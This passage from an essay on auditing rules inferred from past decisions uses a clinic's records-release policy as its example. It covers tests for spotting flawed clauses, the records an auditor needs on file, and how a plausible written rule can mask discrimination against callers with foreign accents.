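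A control group without explanations would reveal this, and *VisionLogic* (2025) included one in its study of image classifiers. But none of these studies tested whether readers can find the errors in a rule, and making errors easier to find is the main reason for writing a rule down. Baer and colleagues suggest testing whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation describes it accurately. For written rules, one could add a bad clause to a list and see whether supervisors who read the list find the problem more often than supervisors who see only the decisions.

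### What an auditor needs on file

An outsider can repeat these tests only if the clinic has kept more than the finished rule.

| On file | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| The examples, including any that somebody removed | Rerun the method and look for facts that nobody recorded |
| The rule language | See which rules the method could never have found |
| Rejected candidates and their scores | Check whether a different rule fitted equally well |
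| Models, versions, prompts and thresholds | Repeat each step and see whether a change of model alters the rule |
| The cases behind each rule | Distinguish a rule based on 200 decisions from one based on two |
| The cases that no rule explains | Look for a missing rule or a clerk who decides differently |
| Who approved the rule, when, and on what evidence | Know whom to question and who can change it |

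For the clause "release if the requester treats the patient and the patient consents", the clinic's file would list cases 1, 7 and 9, with a note that case 7 was also an emergency, so only cases 1 and 9 depend on this clause. It would also list the paper form among the rejected candidates, with cases 9 and 10 as the evidence against it, and include the results of the paired cases.

Organisations are probably most tempted to leave the rejected candidate rules and the unexplained cases out of the file. Findeis and colleagues warn that when several explanations fit, someone could pick the one that supports a prejudice about a demographic group. Listing the rejected candidates makes this easier to detect. The unexplained cases, where the constitution fails to reproduce people's choices, may include a whole category of decisions. For methods based on language models, the file should identify the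 discoverer, annotator and executor separately.

### False assurance

A critic could argue that readable rules do harm because people trust them too easily, whereas a manager who had only a classifier's numerical weights would know that she didn't understand it. Clifford and colleagues call a constitution "easy to overread". In Baer and colleagues' experiment, about 40% of participants with the two worst heatmaps said they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were barely better than guessing. Gajcin and colleagues' participants found the new rules more useful but didn't predict significantly better.

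Findeis and colleagues reply that people can inspect and edit a written principle. This is a strong reply when the clinic adopts the rule as its policy from now on. Whether the old decisions followed the same rule then hardly matters, because the text governs new requests, and a patient who persuades the manager to change a clause changes later decisions.

The reply is much weaker when the clinic uses an inferred rule to justify past decisions. Suppose the clerks have been refusing callers with foreign accents. These callers also tend to lack a consent form, because the clinic prints it only in English, so the rule "no release without consent" fits the refusals well. A caller who objects can argue about consent, and will probably lose, while the real reason never comes up. A readable rule is worse than no explanation here, because it gives the clinic a respectable reason that the clerks didn't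 have. Before citing the rule to anyone it has refused, the clinic should have callers with different accents make the same request, with and without a consent form.
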